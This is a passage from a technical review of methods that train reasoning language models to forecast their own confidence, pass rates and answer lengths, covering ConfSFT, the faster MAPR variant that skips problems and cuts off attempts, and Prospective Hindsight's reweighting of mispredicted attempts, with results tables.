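| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% | 70.8% | 11.1% |

The reductions in length are statistically significant, but the changes in accuracy are not. Hosseini and colleagues also trained models on shuffled confidence labels, which produced smaller reductions or none. This suggests that the content of the forecasts matters, not just the extra fine-tuning. Most of the other experiments on self-prediction lack this control.

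The reasoning may have become shorter because the models learned to use their confidence to decide when to stop. Before training, Nemotron typically wrote another 1,766 tokens after its confidence in its current answer first reached 95%, and continuing from such points improved accuracy little on average. But because forecasting and reasoning share weights, the fine-tuning could also have shortened the reasoning without making the model rely more on its confidence. Hosseini and colleagues found that the mix of reasoning behaviours stayed largely the same, so the models didn't simply stop checking their work.

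Later rounds generally shortened the reasoning further, so the model's behaviour kept changing as the program refreshed the labels. This is the fixed-point problem that Blandfort and Pawar described.

Becoming confident sooner can be harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found many more logical flaws in reasoning where confidence came early than where it built up gradually. Training models to build confidence gradually improved their accuracy on hard problems. This doesn't conflict with the ConfSFT result, because ConfSFT trains a model to report its confidence, while this method changes how the confidence develops.

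### Skipping problems and cutting off attempts

In the faster variant of MAPR, the training program acts on the forecasts. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models*, describe an earlier version under the name MASA-efficient. For the first 120 of 314 training steps, the model makes forecasts and solution attempts in parallel. After that, the forecasts come first and the program uses them in three ways:

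- It skips problems that the model forecasts as trivial or unsolvable, provided that the standard deviation of its 16 pass-rate forecasts is below 0.1.
- It cuts off any attempt that runs to more than twice the predicted length.
- It adds the predicted mathematical concepts to the prompt as hints, so the model also reads part of its own forecast.

To make the early forecasts more reliable, the program also fine-tunes the model on examples where the true pass rate and length replace the predicted ones.

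Skipping removed about 37% of problems on average. Training Qwen3-8B took 35 hours instead of 52.5, and the faster variant reached plain GRPO's accuracy 1.28 times as fast as GRPO did. Its average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 55.7%, compared with 56.1% for the full method. It scored about one point lower on each of the two AIME tests and no lower on the two easier ones. One would expect this pattern if the program skipped hard problems the model could have learned from, but a one-point difference on a 30-problem test could easily be due to chance.

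The forecasts were unreliable when skipping began. Kim and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.485 for identifying problems whose attempts would be all right or all wrong. The F1 score combines the share of skipped problems that belonged in this group with the share of the group that the program skipped. A score of 0.485 means that the program skipped many useful problems, missed many useless ones, or both. The cut-offs were more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.836 for identifying attempts that would turn out wrong.

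A forecast of "unsolvable" can prevent the training that might make it wrong. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time. MAPR's forecasts come in eighths, so the closest one is zero, and the program skips the problem. Yet 16 attempts would include at least one right answer 56% of the time, and under GRPO a lone right answer would get an advantage of +3.87. Without this practice, unless the model improves by working on other problems, its success rate stays near 5% and the closest forecast remains zero.

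The program can't correct the forecast either, because scoring it requires attempts to solve the problem. The false forecast is never tested, as in Boeken and colleagues' example.

Kim and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so a skipped problem wouldn't have come up again anyway. The risk would be greater over several passes, or if the model wrongly forecast failure on a whole type of problem.

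The length limit could make this worse. If a model predicts 1,000 tokens for a problem that takes at least 3,000, the program stops every attempt at 2,000. If the program marks unfinished attempts wrong, the measured pass rate is zero, which rewards the model for predicting that the problem is unsolvable. The program may then skip similar problems.

Kim and colleagues don't attempt the skipped problems because skipping is meant to save computation. They contrast their method with DAPO, which discards uninformative problems only after generating full solutions. But the program could attempt a random tenth of the skipped problems and still keep about nine-tenths of the saving. This would show how often the forecasts are wrong and give the model some practice on problems its forecasts had ruled out.

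### Giving wrong forecasts more weight

*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts in nearly the opposite way. After each attempt, but before the program scores it, the same model predicts success or failure, or marks the outcome as uncertain. If the result contradicts the prediction, the attempt gets more weight in training, by default twice the normal amount. An unexpected success on a hard problem therefore has more influence, whereas MAPR's faster variant might never have allowed the attempt.

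The forecast comes too late to change the current attempt, but it affects what the model learns for later attempts. The table compares this weighting with simpler ones. Accuracy is averaged over training, and the "failed" columns give the share of predicted successes that failed in the last five steps.

| Which attempts get extra weight | Science accuracy | Science, failed | Tool-use accuracy | Tool use, failed |
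|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Random attempts | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| Failures only | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Attempts with wrong forecasts | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |

Random weighting raised accuracy at least as much as weighting by wrong forecasts, so these results don't show that the forecasts helped the model solve problems. Weighting by wrong forecasts may have made the model's predictions of success more trustworthy, although in science, giving extra weight to failures alone worked almost as well. Zhang and colleagues also tried half and double the default extra weight. Both raised science accuracy to nearly 66%, but neither beat random weighting on tool use.
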